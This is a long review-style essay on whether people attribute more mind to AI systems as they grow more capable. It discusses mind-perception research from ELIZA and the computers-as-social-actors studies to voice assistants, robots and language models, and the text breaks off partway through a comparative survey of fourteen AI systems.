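# Do people attribute more mind to AI systems as the systems become more capable?

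## What does it mean to see a mind in a machine, and how is it measured?

Mind attribution, which psychologists also call mind perception, means treating or judging an entity as having mental states or capacities, whether or not it has them. People do this constantly with one another, often with pets, occasionally with cars and storms, and increasingly with chatbots. It overlaps with anthropomorphism, the broader habit of ascribing human-like characteristics, including mental ones, to nonhuman things. Someone who says a chatbot "got confused" or "was trying to be nice" is attributing a mind to it, at least in a loose sense.

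Whether such judgments follow a system's capability is an empirical question. Capability means what a system can reliably do, as measured by its success on tasks, and is separate from how the system comes across. If people saw more mind in more capable systems, the impression of a mind would be a rough guide to performance. But if that impression comes mostly from a friendly tone or a human name, a user who feels that somebody is there has learned very little about whether the system will get a tax calculation right, and trust based on that feeling will match the system's success rate only by chance.

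Researchers can study whether people attribute minds to AI systems without settling whether those systems have minds. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use "inflationists" for people who hold that at least some attributions of mind to large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) are accurate or appropriate, and "deflationists" for people who hold that none are. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that nobody can currently settle whether an AI system is conscious, because no theory of consciousness is generally accepted, but that existing methods can show how conscious people take a system to be, and why. A rating of 5 out of 7 for a chatbot's capacity to feel fear shows what the rater thinks, not whether the chatbot can feel fear.

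### Agency and experience

Most current research describes attributed minds using two dimensions from Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). Visitors to their survey website compared 13 characters: seven living humans (including a fetus, a five-year-old girl and a man in a persistent vegetative state), a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot built for social interaction. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain. For each of the 78 possible pairs of characters, respondents marked on a five-point scale which of the two had more of that capacity. The researchers averaged each character's ratings on each of 18 capacities, then looked for capacities on which the characters ranked in much the same order.

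The capacities fell into two groups. Experience, the attributed capacity to feel, consisted of hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency, the attributed capacity to think, plan, act and control oneself, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. People can attribute much of one and little of the other. Respondents, for example, gave God a lot of agency and little experience. A robot may likewise seem able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear, as Theriault and Young (2014) observe, while people see a baby the opposite way.

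Agency and experience relate differently to moral judgments. In further surveys, Gray and colleagues asked respondents which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, and which it would pain them more to harm. Punishment correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22), while reluctance to harm correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). So if people came to see more agency in AI systems but no more experience, one would expect them to blame the systems more readily without feeling any greater need to protect them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against inferring from a system's perceived competence or agency that it has feelings, welfare or moral standing.

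Psychologists disagree about how many dimensions there are. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, object that people who rank characters on one capacity at a time never have to think about how the capacities relate to each other. Joy and pain might produce similar rankings even if nobody thinks of them as related. In their first study, each participant instead judged a single character, either a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities, and the researchers looked at which capacities people attributed or denied together. The capacities fell into three groups: body (hunger, pain, tiredness), heart (embarrassment, pride, telling right from wrong) and mind (remembering, seeing, communicating, making choices). When the same researchers had people compare characters again, agency and experience reappeared, so the number of dimensions depends a good deal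 on what raters are comparing.

In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) also finds three dimensions, which split into five under some conditions, and criticizes the original agency dimension for grouping planning and self-control with memory and emotion recognition. A single dimension, running from no mind to the mind of an adult human, is also plausible. The 2007 figures give it some support, since experience alone accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for only 8%.

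The dispute matters less for machines than it might seem, because all of the accounts with several dimensions separate hunger and pain from memory and choice, and that separation shows up most strongly when people judge chatbots. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 American adults without a background in AI rated language models on 40 capacities, using a scale from 1 to 7. Mind items averaged 4.68, heart items 2.63 and body items 1.66. But the complaint that agency combines very different capacities does have some force here. The older scheme counts both remembering things and telling right from wrong as agency, so a single agency score can hide a large gap between them.

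### Believing, reacting and predicting

Researchers use "attributing a mind" to mean at least three things: a belief a person states when asked, a social reaction that happens without much thought, and a method of prediction.

What people say they believe about a chatbot's mind can differ from how they react to it, as Lee and Hahn (2024) found in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*. Their 137 Korean participants discussed a stressful event from their own lives with Allen, a scripted chatbot with a human-like picture and short typing delays. Participants then rated statements about Allen, such as whether it could think by itself or had the capacity to feel pain. The average rating was 2.9 out of 7, leaning toward disagreement. Next, they read a cartoon in which Allen receives an unwanted gift and tells the giver that it likes it, and they wrote down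 why Allen had answered that way. Eighty-three of the 137 gave a reason that attributed a mental state to Allen, for instance that it might not want to hurt the giver's feelings. Lee and Hahn counted answers that attributed the reply to the algorithm as attributing no mental state.

Lee and Hahn interpret the written answers as implicit attribution, which happens automatically and without awareness. This fits the theory that people treat computers as social actors when the computers offer enough social cues, which are features people associate with other people, such as conversation, a voice, a face or a name. Their interpretation may be too strong, because a cartoon about a white lie is a story, and readers explain characters' actions by their motives without believing that the characters exist. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) calls such playful attributions "ironic"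 and those that a person would sincerely endorse on reflection "unironic". He concedes that the distinction is blurred, and that many users of companion chatbots may not know which kind of attribution they are making.

Treating a machine as having a mind can also be a way to predict what it will do. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers a person playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move. The player could in principle work from the machine's circuits and the laws of nature (the physical stance) or from knowledge of its program (the design stance). With a good chess computer, neither is feasible in practice, even for the people who built it. The player can instead take the intentional stance, which *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) lays out as a procedure. The player decides to treat the machine as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought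 to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. If the computer has information about the board and a goal of checkmate, the player should expect it to make the most reasonable move.

People can use this strategy without believing anything about the machine's inner life. The 1971 paper describes the choice of stance as "pragmatic", and a player can drop it when the computer needs repair. Ten years later Dennett made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense of the word, but people who use the strategy need not accept that. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that few studies of human–robot interaction have set out to examine whether people think a robot's mental states exist, as opposed to whether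 they describe the robot in those terms.

The intentional stance gives a reason to expect attribution to rise with capability. On Dennett's account, the stance is useful when a system is close to optimally designed for its goals and too complicated to predict in any other way, and a strong chess program meets both conditions better than a weak one. But the stance already works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough, so someone could adopt it toward a very simple device and have little room to attribute more mind to a more capable one. The stance also gives no special role to pain, joy or embarrassment. Theriault and Young roughly equate its target with agency. If so, it would give no reason to expect attributions of experience to rise with capability.

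### Why people see minds at all

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), which sets out the leading psychological theory, proposes that anthropomorphism has three causes: how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, the wish to explain and understand what another agent does, and the wish for social contact. A machine's capability is not one of these causes, so in this theory it can matter only by affecting one of them.

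Of the factors that lead people to attribute minds to machines, knowledge about humans is the easiest to trigger. A machine that replies in fluent sentences resembles a person in the one respect that the user can observe, whether or not its answers are right. If this were the whole explanation, we would expect attribution to jump when a system starts to converse and to change little afterwards.

The wish to understand could lead people to attribute either more or less mind to systems as they become more capable. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by one of the theory's originators, describes this wish as a desire for control, predictability and understanding in dealing with one's surroundings. A very capable system is often hard to predict, which should encourage people to explain its behaviour by beliefs and goals. A broken system is also hard to predict, and Harris (2020)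 notes that people are more likely to anthropomorphise things that fail to work as intended, because blaming the fault on the machine's mind helps them keep a sense of control. People may therefore attribute more mind to a printer that jams every morning than to one that works. If so, making a system more reliable would lower attribution.

Users of the same software differ in how much they want company. This desire may also affect a different part of the mind they attribute to the software. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) examined whether the desire for mastery and the desire for affiliation draw people's attention to different dimensions of mind, agency or experience. If they do, two people who use the same chatbot for different purposes could form different impressions of it, one of something that plans and the other of something that feels.

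### What each measure misses

Researchers have no standard instrument for measuring how much mind people see in a machine. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for valid and reliable questionnaires on the minds of humanoid robots and kept 11. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and found conflicts between what people report about robots and what their non-verbal behaviour or brain activity suggests, so a study's result can depend on which measure it uses.

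Rating scales are the most common measure. They show degrees of perceived mind and keep agency separate from experience, but the ratings can easily change even when the AI systems do not. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a video of under five minutes that presented language models as companions, and showed others a video that presented them as machines or as tools. The companion group's average rating over all 40 capacities was 3.37, compared with 2.80 for the machine group, 2.90 for the tool group, and 2.89 for people who saw no video.

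A less obvious weakness is the wording of the questions. Participants rate how "capable" a system is of remembering, reasoning or communicating, and someone who answers 6 may simply mean that it performs well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* separates this functional agency from a stronger kind that involves intention or responsibility, but a rating does not show which kind the rater meant. A rise in agency ratings could therefore reflect only a rise in perceived capability. Experience items, such as those about hunger, carry less of this risk because feeling hunger is not part of doing a task well.

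Yes/no polls are cheap to repeat and simple to report, but they discard differences of degree, and the result depends heavily on the threshold the question sets. Comșa cites a representative survey in which about 20% of American adults judged that sentient AI already exists. Shevlin cites a study in which roughly two-thirds of participants put the probability that ChatGPT has conscious experiences above zero, and a survey across seventy countries in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. These results do not contradict each other. A person can think it barely possible that ChatGPT is conscious, have once believed that it was, and still answer no when asked whether sentient AI exists. Because the questions differ, the three percentages can't be read as a trend.

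Coding people's own words avoids suggesting ideas to them, and trained raters can do it consistently. The two coders in the white-lie study agreed well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But people also use mental vocabulary because it is convenient. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that scientists who evaluate language models ask what the models know and which moral beliefs they encode. Some of those scientists would presumably deny that they meant this literally.

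Measuring behaviour, such as politeness to a computer, avoids relying on what people are willing to admit. But people may be polite out of habit, good manners or as a joke, and their politeness seldom shows whether they attribute thoughts, feelings or both to the machine. I would not trust any of the four measures alone, and agreement between two of them is stronger evidence than a large sample on one.

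### Three possible curves

If attribution of mind scales with capability, it keeps rising as capability rises. If it saturates, it rises with the first few cues and then stays flat as capability increases further. Attributions of agency and experience could also differ, with one rising with capability while the other stays flat.

Three imaginary systems succeed at 20%, 50% and 80% of the same set of tasks. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

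| Pattern | Weak system (20%) | Middling system (50%) | Strong system (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Saturation | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Separate curves: agency | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Separate curves: experience | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A study needs at least three levels of capability to distinguish scaling from saturation. The two look identical if it compares only the weak and middling systems, and if it compares only the middling and strong ones, saturation looks as if capability had never mattered. Even three levels can miss the point where the rise levels off. If the weak system already talks like a person, the whole rise may have happened before the first measurement, and the saturation row would show 3.5 throughout.

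Averaging agency and experience into a single mind score causes a different problem. Suppose the separate curves are the true ones and a researcher gives equal weight to each of the 11 experience items and 7 agency items from 2007. The score goes from 1.7 to 2.3 to 2.9. This looks like a weak rise in mind in general, although agency has risen by three points and experience hasn't risen at all.

Saturation can also easily happen by accident. If raters would give the three systems 5, 7 and 9 on an unlimited scale, they can only give them 5, 7 and 7 on a seven-point scale. Malle mentions this ceiling as a known problem with ratings of human adults. It can distort results even when the average is below 7, because anyone who gives the middle system a 7 can't rate the strong one higher. Changes can also be lost at the bottom of the scale. Body items averaged 1.66, so someone who used to find machine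 hunger absurd and now finds it very unlikely will probably choose 1 both times.

Raters can also change their standard. Chen and colleagues remark that progress in language models is shifting notions of what it means to be intelligent. Suppose researchers survey new participants every two years about the best chatbot of the day, and people grade each one against what they have come to expect of software. Three successive chatbots might all get 3.5, although the same people would have given them 2.0, 3.5 and 5.0 if they had seen all three together. Having each participant rate every system side by side avoids this problem, but participants who see three systems in a row may guess that they are supposed to find a difference. Including fixed points of comparison in every survey, such as a dog or a thermostat, would at least show whether the standard had changed.

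The opposite error is to conclude that attribution rises with capability when the rise has another cause, mainly style. More capable systems have usually also been more pleasant to talk to. Shevlin gives the example of ChatGPT. Its underlying model was no major advance in raw capability on earlier ones, but its makers had tuned it for conversation and opened it to the public. He thinks that such deliberate human-like design explains much of the growth in attribution. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), a model's warmth predicted how human-like people found it, while its competence predicted trust and usefulness but not human-likeness. Someone who compared an old, stiff chatbot with a new, warm one might therefore mistake an effect of warmth for an effect of capability.

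A clean test therefore needs to use the same measure throughout, score agency and experience separately, and leave room for ratings to rise or fall. It must compare at least three systems whose success rates the researchers have measured and whose successes and failures participants see. The systems must also share a conversational style, including their name, tone, answer length and way of talking about themselves, so that only the quality of their work differs. This last condition is the hardest to meet because some of a system's capability shows in the conversation itself, such as recalling an earlier remark or identifying what the user left out. Researchers cannot remove those signs to keep the style constant without also weakening the system.

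## How much mind did people see in simple chatbots, voice assistants and robots?

Nobody ran a test like that on the early systems. But if attribution of mind levels off at low capability, people should see minds in things that can do almost nothing, as long as a few social cues are present. That prediction is easy to check without such a test.

The most extreme case is a short silent film that Heider and Simmel (1944) showed to students in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. In the film, two triangles and a disc move around, and in and out of, a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 of the students simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, while the others described the shapes as living beings, usually people. Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, cite the film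 as evidence that shapes with no human features can seem to have minds if their movements resemble a social encounter, such as a big triangle chasing a small one.

A triangle has essentially no capabilities, so the students weren't responding to its performance. It is less clear what they believed. Heider and Simmel's film had a plot, and viewers who are asked what happened will tell the plot. The white-lie cartoon about Allen the chatbot has the same problem. The film shows how little it takes for people to use mental language, but not whether any of the students would have agreed, on reflection, that a triangle can be angry.

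### ELIZA

The first famous chatbot was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* credits it as the first program designed explicitly for interacting with people. Users typed on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program typed its replies on the same typewriter. In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum explained exactly how the program worked, partly because he hoped readers would stop being impressed by it.

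The program searched each message for a keyword and then built a reply out of the user's own words. Suppose someone types "You are very helpful." As the program scans the sentence, it swaps first and second person, which gives "I are very helpful." The keyword is "you", so it tries the patterns listed under that word. The first requires the phrase "I remind you of" and fails. The second requires "I are" with anything before or after it, and it fits. The program adds the remaining words, "very helpful", to a stock opening and types "What makes you think I am very helpful". Each time the same pattern fits, it uses the next opening on its list, so no opening repeats until the list runs out. The program doesn't use the meaning of "helpful", so a nonsense word in its place would have produced an equally grammatical reply.

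A few refinements made the replies seem cleverer. Keywords were ranked, so given "I know everybody laughed at me", the program could respond to "everybody" rather than "I" and ask who in particular the user was thinking of. If it found no keyword, it could type something that suits almost any remark, such as "Please go on". It also kept reworded copies of sentences in which "my" had been the main keyword, and could type one of those instead. In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user mentions early on that a boyfriend made them come here. Much later the user types only "Bullies", and the program seems insightful when it uses the stored sentence to ask whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend.

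The largest set of keywords tried with ELIZA by 1966 contained about 50. Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told. ELIZA could not do this, and it discarded nearly everything users typed. He had it imitate a psychotherapist because patients accept a therapist who seems to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA seemed to understand mostly because users made similar assumptions, crediting it with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that it did not have. People later gave the name "ELIZA effect" to this tendency to read understanding into text that a simple rule has produced.

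There is much less evidence about ELIZA's users than the program's fame suggests. Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that the program was not human, but he didn't report how many, what he had told them beforehand, or how many were easy to convince. In a follow-up article a year later, he added that his secretary had begun a conversation with ELIZA and, after a few moments, asked him to leave the room. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on his 1976 book, lists the reactions that shocked him: people wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists proposed automated therapy, and people believed that the program had solved the problem of understanding language.

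These stories are also evidence for different things. A user who can't be persuaded that ELIZA is a program thinks a person is typing at the other end, and attributes a mind to that imagined person rather than to the machine. The secretary is better evidence of attributing mind to a program, because by Weizenbaum's later account she had watched him develop ELIZA and knew what it was. But she may have wanted privacy simply because her boss could read what she was typing about her personal life.

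Researchers have since used ELIZA as a baseline against language models, but nobody measured how much mind its first users saw in it. Ratings of Allen, the scripted chatbot in the Korean experiment, give a rough idea of how much they might have seen. Lee and Hahn gave Allen nearly every social cue that text allows. Besides the human-like picture and typing delays, it had a human name, used "I", varied its wording and made small talk. It also used software that guessed which relationship and which emotion a participant was writing about, so its replies fitted better than ELIZA's. Even so, its average mind rating was only 2.9 out of 7. Lee and Hahn didn't test a version of Allen without the social cues, so we don't know how much the cues affected the rating.

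### Politeness to a desktop computer

Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and their colleagues tried to replace anecdotes with experiments. Starting at Stanford in the early 1990s, they repeated social psychology studies with a computer in place of one of the people and checked whether the findings still held. The "computers are social actors" theory came from this work.

Their best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers in the way they are to each other. People rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does. The researchers had students work through a tutoring session on a desktop computer. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure in detail. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture, supposedly selected to suit the student's knowledge, and then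 gave a 12-question test. All students saw the same facts and questions and were told they had got the same eight questions right. While going through the answers, the computer also praised its own teaching. Students then rated the session on adjectives such as "helpful", "competent" and "warm". Half gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them, and half on an identical computer in the next room.

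On the overall index, students who answered on the same computer gave an average of 5.6, and those who had moved next door gave 4.5. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The result was striking because the machine had so few humanlike cues. It had no face, voice or name, called itself "this computer" and never "I", and used no language that implied feelings.

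Related experiments found similar effects. Users preferred computers that flattered them. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review that lists several of these effects, reports that people who shared a team colour with a computer thought better of it and cooperated with it more than people on the opposing team did.

Nass and Reeves held that these responses are "mindless", which *Talking body* describes as instinctive or lacking in deliberation. They argued that for nearly all of human history, only people gave praise or took turns in a conversation, so people evolved quick, automatic reactions to these behaviours, and a few decades of computers haven't changed those reactions. They expected the effect in everyone, including people who used computers every day.

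If that is right, the experiments are weaker evidence about mind attribution than they first seem. Nass and his colleagues explicitly distinguished their effect from anthropomorphism, which they regarded as a conscious belief that takes effort to maintain. Someone can be polite to a computer by reflex while being certain that it has no feelings. So even if the politeness result holds up fully, it shows that a very limited machine can trigger social habits, but not, without further argument, that people perceive a mind in it.

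The politeness result may not be reliable either. Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 participants in the Netherlands, closely following the original scripts. Both groups' answers averaged 5.7 and varied by similar amounts. The original comparison used only ten students per group and found a gap of roughly one and a half standard deviations. The new sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a gap a third of that size.

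Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new. In the early 1990s even daily users mostly typed documents and email, and a computer that commented on its own performance was a novelty. There are other possible explanations, some of which she raises herself. Participants in 2022 may have assumed that all computers are connected through the cloud, so moving to the next room wouldn't have made their answers feel private, and they might have been polite in both rooms. The effect may also never have been nearly as large as the first 20 students suggested, and a replication 30 years later can't distinguish an effect that faded from one that was mostly luck.

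Other findings count against the strong version of the theory, in which people apply human social rules to any machine that gives social cues. *One size fits all* (2026) adapted a test of everyday considerateness for robots and found that participants treated robots less considerately than people, even after the researchers adjusted the setting and materials. Defenders can reply that desktop computers are no longer a good test of the theory. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) expects the theory to hold for chatbots and language models because they are still emerging and give richer cues than desktop computers did. That may be correct, but it implies that the response isn't the fixed and universal reflex Nass and Reeves described.

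If the effect faded, people stopped responding socially to desktop computers during the same decades in which those computers became far more powerful. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that people attribute more mind to more capable systems, although the tutoring program itself was as limited in 2022 as in 1994.

### Alexa, Siri and a robot vacuum cleaner

Voice assistants entered millions of homes when they could do little more than play music, set timers and look things up. They had voices and names, though, and children seem to have responded readily to these. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The Minds of Machines*, asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's Alexa and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The children credited Alexa with more ability than the Roomba to think and to have feelings, such as getting upset when someone is mean to it. They mostly denied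 that either device could feel physical sensations such as pain or tickling.

The comparison is informative because the Roomba isn't obviously less capable than Alexa. It moves around by itself, avoids obstacles and finishes a household chore, none of which Alexa can do. If children judged mainly by independent action, they should have attributed more mind to the Roomba. But Alexa answers questions, which a child could reasonably regard as the cleverer skill, so the comparison can't separate the effect of conversation as a social cue from its effect as a capability. The pattern of answers is easier to interpret. The children attributed some mental capacities to Alexa but not bodily feelings, much as the American adults in Chen and colleagues' study did with language models.

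Adults who used voice assistants often showed little sign of personifying them. In *Personification of the Amazon Alexa* (2018), Lopatovska and Williams collected diaries from 19 Alexa users. Fewer than half reported anything the researchers counted as personification, mostly routine courtesy such as saying "please" and "thank you". Two people told Alexa off or declared their love for it. In *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 people who used assistants such as Siri and found that jokes and other human touches had led users to expect more than the software could deliver.

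The 19 diaries and 14 interviews count against a simple version of early saturation, in which a voice, a name and some conversation are enough to produce most of the effect in nearly everyone. Alexa had all three, yet many of its adult users treated it as an appliance. This evidence can't establish how common personification is, though, and diaries miss a good deal, because someone who briefly thinks Alexa is being stubborn may forget it before writing that evening's entry.

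### Robots with and without faces

Thellman and colleagues found in their review that people generally attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, although the pattern seems to depend on whether the machine behaves in a socially interactive way. An ordinary laptop can do far more than most social robots, so this ordering matches resemblance to a person more closely than it matches capability.

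In *Robots with Display Screens*, Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013) had 30 participants each meet the same wheeled healthcare robot three times. Each time, the robot came into the room, explained how to put on a blood pressure cuff, took a reading, announced the result and left. Only the screen differed between visits, showing a realistic human face, a silver version of that face with blank holes for eyes, or the words "healthcare robot". After each visit, participants rated the robot on three capacities related to agency (thinking, recognising emotions, communicating) and three related to experience (pleasure, pain, consciousness).

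Participants attributed more agency and more experience to the robot when it had a human or silver face than when it had no face, although it did its job equally well every time. The silver face looked clearly less human to them than the human face (39 compared with 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, with 22 for no face). Even so, while the robot scored higher on both dimensions with the human face than with the silver one, the difference was not statistically significant.

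This looks like a small example of saturation, since the first cue raised attribution and improving it added little that the study could detect. But with 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the two faces, and the result for experience was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.072). Participants also saw all three versions and knew the researchers wanted to learn which one people preferred, so the purpose of changing the face must have been fairly easy to guess.

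A larger experiment found nearly the opposite pattern. Martini and colleagues blended a picture of a mechanical-looking robot step by step into a humanoid robot, and then into a human. They asked 160 people how much the figure in each picture seemed to be alive, have a mind, feel pain after a fall, enjoy time with friends and be good at conversation. The ratings hardly changed between the mechanical robot and the humanoid one, but they began to rise once human features appeared and kept rising as the pictures became more human.

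The two results are compatible if the first rise comes from having a face at all. All of Martini and colleagues' pictures showed heads, including the mechanical one, so any effect of a face was already present at the start of their series. Attribution would then rise when a face appears, stay flat across different kinds of robot, and rise again as the robot starts to look like an actual person. This is a guess, since nobody has tested the whole range in one experiment, and the pictures didn't do anything while the healthcare robot did. But it shows why it is risky to conclude from one flat stretch that attribution has reached its limit, as someone who had tested only the robots in Martini and colleagues' series would have done.

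### Machines that go wrong

Some evidence suggests that people see more mind in a machine when it performs worse. Waytz and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested whether the wish to understand a machine leads people to anthropomorphise it. In one study, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires of its own. The causation could run either way, because a person who already thinks of a laptop as spiteful may remember more of its crashes. So the researchers also gave people descriptions of gadgets and varied whether a gadget sounded predictable or unpredictable. People attributed more mind to the gadgets that sounded unpredictable.

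Martini and colleagues draw the same lesson from earlier research, and add that people are more likely to see a mind behind behaviour that has bad consequences. This fits everyday experience, where people rarely think of a lift as having intentions when it arrives on the right floor.

In *No Fair!!* (Short and colleagues, 2010), people played rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. With some players the robot played fairly. With others it sometimes lost a round and announced that it had won, and with a third group it sometimes changed its hand after seeing the player's. People were more engaged with the cheating robots and attributed more mental states to them. They tended to put the false announcement down to a malfunction, but the changed hand down to a wish to win.

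So an error seems to suggest a mind most strongly when there is an obvious motive for it. That makes the cheating robot a poor example of low capability. To cheat, it has to detect the other player's move, work out that it is losing and change its hand in time, so it may seem more competent than a robot that plays fairly.

Studies of whether mistakes make a robot seem more human-like have had mixed results. In *To Err Is Human(-like)* (2013), Salem and colleagues had a humanoid robot tell people where to put kitchen items. For some people, the robot's gestures partly contradicted its words. These people made more mistakes but found the robot more human-like and likeable than people who saw matching gestures did. In *To Err Is Robot* (2017), Mirnig and colleagues also found that people liked a faulty robot better than a flawless one, but its faults made no significant difference to how human-like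 or intelligent they thought it was. Neither study directly measured how much mind people saw in the robot.

Weizenbaum suggested in 1966 that a puzzling reply may make people think more highly of a conversational partner, because they invent a clever reason for it. They can keep doing this for a while, but once their explanations become too elaborate or contradict each other, they may decide that the partner isn't as smart as they had thought. This would account for results in both directions, since a few odd errors would raise attribution of mind but constant errors would destroy it.

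These findings count against the idea that perceived mind simply rises with capability, because over at least part of the range one can rise as the other falls. But better machines won't necessarily seem to have less mind, since Waytz and colleagues varied predictability rather than capability. If unpredictability is what leads people to see a mind, a jammed printer and a strong chess program should both seem to have more mind than a dull, dependable machine whose capability lies between theirs.

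### Harming an AI for five cents

In the studies so far, people often treated machines more warmly than their stated beliefs would suggest. *Moral Concern for AI* (Allen, Lewis and Caviola, 2025) examined that gap with real money. In its experiment, 498 Americans played a three-round game with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. In each round, a participant could press a button to harm the AI and earn a small bonus, or leave it alone and earn nothing extra. The AI vividly simulated suffering when harmed and expressed gratitude when spared. On average, participants harmed it in 1.4 of the 3 rounds, and they became less willing to do so as the game went on.

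Lucius Caviola, one of the researchers, described the study further in a podcast interview, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*. The bonus was five cents a round. The AI claimed throughout to be conscious, and the researchers told participants that, according to experts, nobody could rule out that it might suffer. Most participants still rated its capacity to suffer at or very near zero, both before and after the game, though ratings rose slightly by the end. Participants who spared it usually wrote that it probably couldn't suffer but that hurting it was still wrong, or that they didn't want to be the kind of person who would do it.

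To test whether people were simply avoiding unpleasant text, the researchers told another group that the replies had been written before the study began, so pressing a button only determined which one appeared. Those participants were entirely willing to press "harm", and were less likely to say that they felt they had interacted with "someone". On PRISM, Caviola concluded that people need to feel that somebody is there, responding to them, even if they don't believe that somebody is conscious.

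A less dramatic interpretation is that people were weighing a small worry against a small reward. Even if the chance of causing real pain is "very close to zero", say 1%, a person might sensibly give up five cents to avoid it, particularly after hearing that experts can't exclude the possibility. This would also explain why people did more harm when the researchers offered more money. But it can't fully explain the results, because many participants gave reasons that had to do with their own character and not with the AI's pain.

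GPT-4o can also do vastly more than ELIZA, and the experiment did not compare it with anything weaker, so the result doesn't show that a primitive chatbot would have been spared as often. Comparison with the pre-written version, which used the same kind of text, does show that the response depended heavily on whether participants thought the AI was replying to them live, as ELIZA did. Other research suggests that people's moral concern doesn't depend on any single feature. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024), 1,163 people judged descriptions of AIs that varied in 11 features, including autonomy and emotional expression. Every feature made harming the AI seem more wrong, and a human-like body and prosocial behaviour were among those that mattered most.

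### A low threshold and an unknown slope

People clearly need little prompting to attribute some kind of mind. They talk about the motives of moving triangles, and they give a robot higher ratings when its screen shows a face, even if the robot does nothing new. These findings don't show that attribution stays the same as systems become more capable, or that today's best systems would get about the same response as ELIZA did.

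The evidence doesn't support that inference, because almost none of these experiments varied capability. Broadbent and colleagues deliberately kept it constant, so their experiment can show that a face matters but can't rule out an effect of competence. Comparing studies of more and less capable systems doesn't help either, because their measures can't be put on a single scale. They include written stories about triangles, adjectives about a tutoring session and ratings of a chatbot's capacity for fear.

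The low ratings also have plenty of room to rise. Social habits may have less, since people who already say "please" to a smart speaker may not become much more polite. An early plateau is therefore more plausible for automatic reactions than for stated beliefs, and a single curve may not describe both.

In his 1966 paper on ELIZA, Weizenbaum asked how one might systematically degrade the program's performance to find the points at which users stop finding it credible. Asking users about ELIZA at each stage of degradation would have been a first test of whether the mind they saw in it depended on what it could do. The paper reports no results from such an experiment.

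## Are more capable systems rated higher when people compare them?

Weizenbaum imagined making one program gradually worse. Later researchers have mostly asked people to rate several different systems and compared the ratings. These studies are the most direct evidence on whether people attribute more mind to more capable systems, because people answer the same questions about weak and strong machines. However, systems that differ in capability usually also differ in purpose, appearance and manner.

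### Fourteen AIs on one scale

The broadest comparison is in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 975 American adults about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a chicken, a corporation, a toddler and an adult human. Each participant rated a random 13 of the 26, each shown with a picture and a two-sentence description. Two questions about agency asked how much the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how much it can exercise self-control. Two questions about experience asked how much it can feel pain and how much it can feel pleasure, whether physical or emotional. Answers ran from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal").

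| Dimension | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.01 | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.64 | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | 96.93 |

Jennie is a robot puppy that keeps people company. Cicero is a program from Meta that plays Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate with and often deceive one another.

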